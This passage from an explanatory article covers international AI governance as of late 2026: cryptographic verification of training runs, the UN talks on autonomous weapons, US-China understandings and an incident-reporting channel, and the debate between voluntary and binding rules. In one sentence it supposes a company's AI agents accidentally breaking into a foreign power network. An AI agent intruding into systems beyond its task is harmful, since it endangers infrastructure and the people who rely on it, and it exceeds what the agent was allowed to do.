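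Cryptography is another partial answer. A developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a run stayed below a threshold without disclosing the model, the data or the training method. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced how much information leaked in six limited verification tasks. He thinks such methods could slow the cycle of suspicion, especially if the inspected country could see exactly what the inspectors had collected and kept. But nobody has shown that they would work across a whole country against a hostile intelligence service, and a proof about registered chips would not cover unregistered ones.

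Daley also wants governments to test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did this for about two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. The tests could establish how large a hidden run must be for inspectors to notice it, and how soon they would notice. The timing matters because a developer can copy a finished model within hours, and punishing the developer would not bring the copies back.

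There may be no bargain to verify. Daley's scheme assumes that both countries would rather have warning of each other's training runs than be able to surprise each other. If the leading country believes that a short lead in AI will give it lasting dominance, it has little reason to announce its training runs, however well the equipment protects its secrets.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

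| Arrangement | Legal force | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| UN process on autonomous weapons | A mandate to develop a text | Whether governments meet and produce one |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Spoken, as described by one side | Almost nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced by both governments | Whether they meet, but not whether they report every incident |
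| White House accord | Voluntary | Whether companies appoint auditors and publish the results |
| Anthropic and OpenAI evaluator pledges | Voluntary | Whether evaluators start work, and whatever they may publish |
| EU AI Act | Binding | The Commission can examine models and fine developers |
| Illinois audit law | Binding | Whether a developer has had an audit |
| US rule on rented computing | Binding, though its legal basis is uncertain | Officials can inspect suppliers' and operators' records |

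The UN process takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict landmines and ban blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, after discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In October a Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, had proposed that they start negotiating and finish a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Days later, 163 states voted at the United Nations for a resolution calling for negotiations.

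Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference's members agreed only to "develop" an instrument over two years and to decide later whether it should be binding. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity.

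The verb used in a commitment matters less than whether the commitment gives anyone a way to check it. For example, a person might approve every target a weapon proposes without having time to consider any of them, yet an inspector who examined the weapon afterwards would find that a human had been involved.

The American and Chinese leaders reached an even looser understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. Later in the interview he said the agreement covered every "major military operation", which is much narrower. Judges interpreting the French statements on nuclear testing in 1974 had the speaker's own words, but no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is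 no text to settle which description is right.

The US and Chinese governments have put more in writing about their dialogue. In September both announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements are nearly identical, but the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round that month, and the governments set the next for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

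A reporting channel could be useful even without limits on AI. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network by accident, Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington had not ordered an attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether the agreement defines an incident and who would answer the call. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary, argues that the governments must also decide how soon to report, what to share, and what happens if one of them stays silent. If the agreement defined an incident and set a deadline for reporting it, each government could at least accuse the other of a specific breach.

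A treaty limiting AI itself looks a long way off. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### The case for voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules can point out that fixed thresholds quickly go out of date. A company can change its testing methods in a week, while a legislature may need years to replace a bad threshold. Early laws may also require the wrong tests, and companies will then spend their effort passing those tests instead of looking for new dangers. American encryption controls left weak settings in common software for years after the government relaxed the controls.

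Voluntary arrangements can also begin before governments know what they want. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and recommends confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military research. Rivals used such measures during the Cold War to reduce misunderstandings without agreeing to give up weapons. At Asilomar, voluntary rules also came before compulsory ones.

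This is a good case for leaving test methods flexible. It is a weaker case for leaving promises flexible, because a company can revise them just as quickly when they become expensive to keep. The 2023 White House commitments were also hard to check because they let companies decide what evidence to publish.

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by making disclosure compulsory and leaving the details open to revision. The EU already does some of this, with compulsory investigations and a computation threshold that officials can update. Companies could still experiment with better tests, but they could not withhold the results from the regulator.
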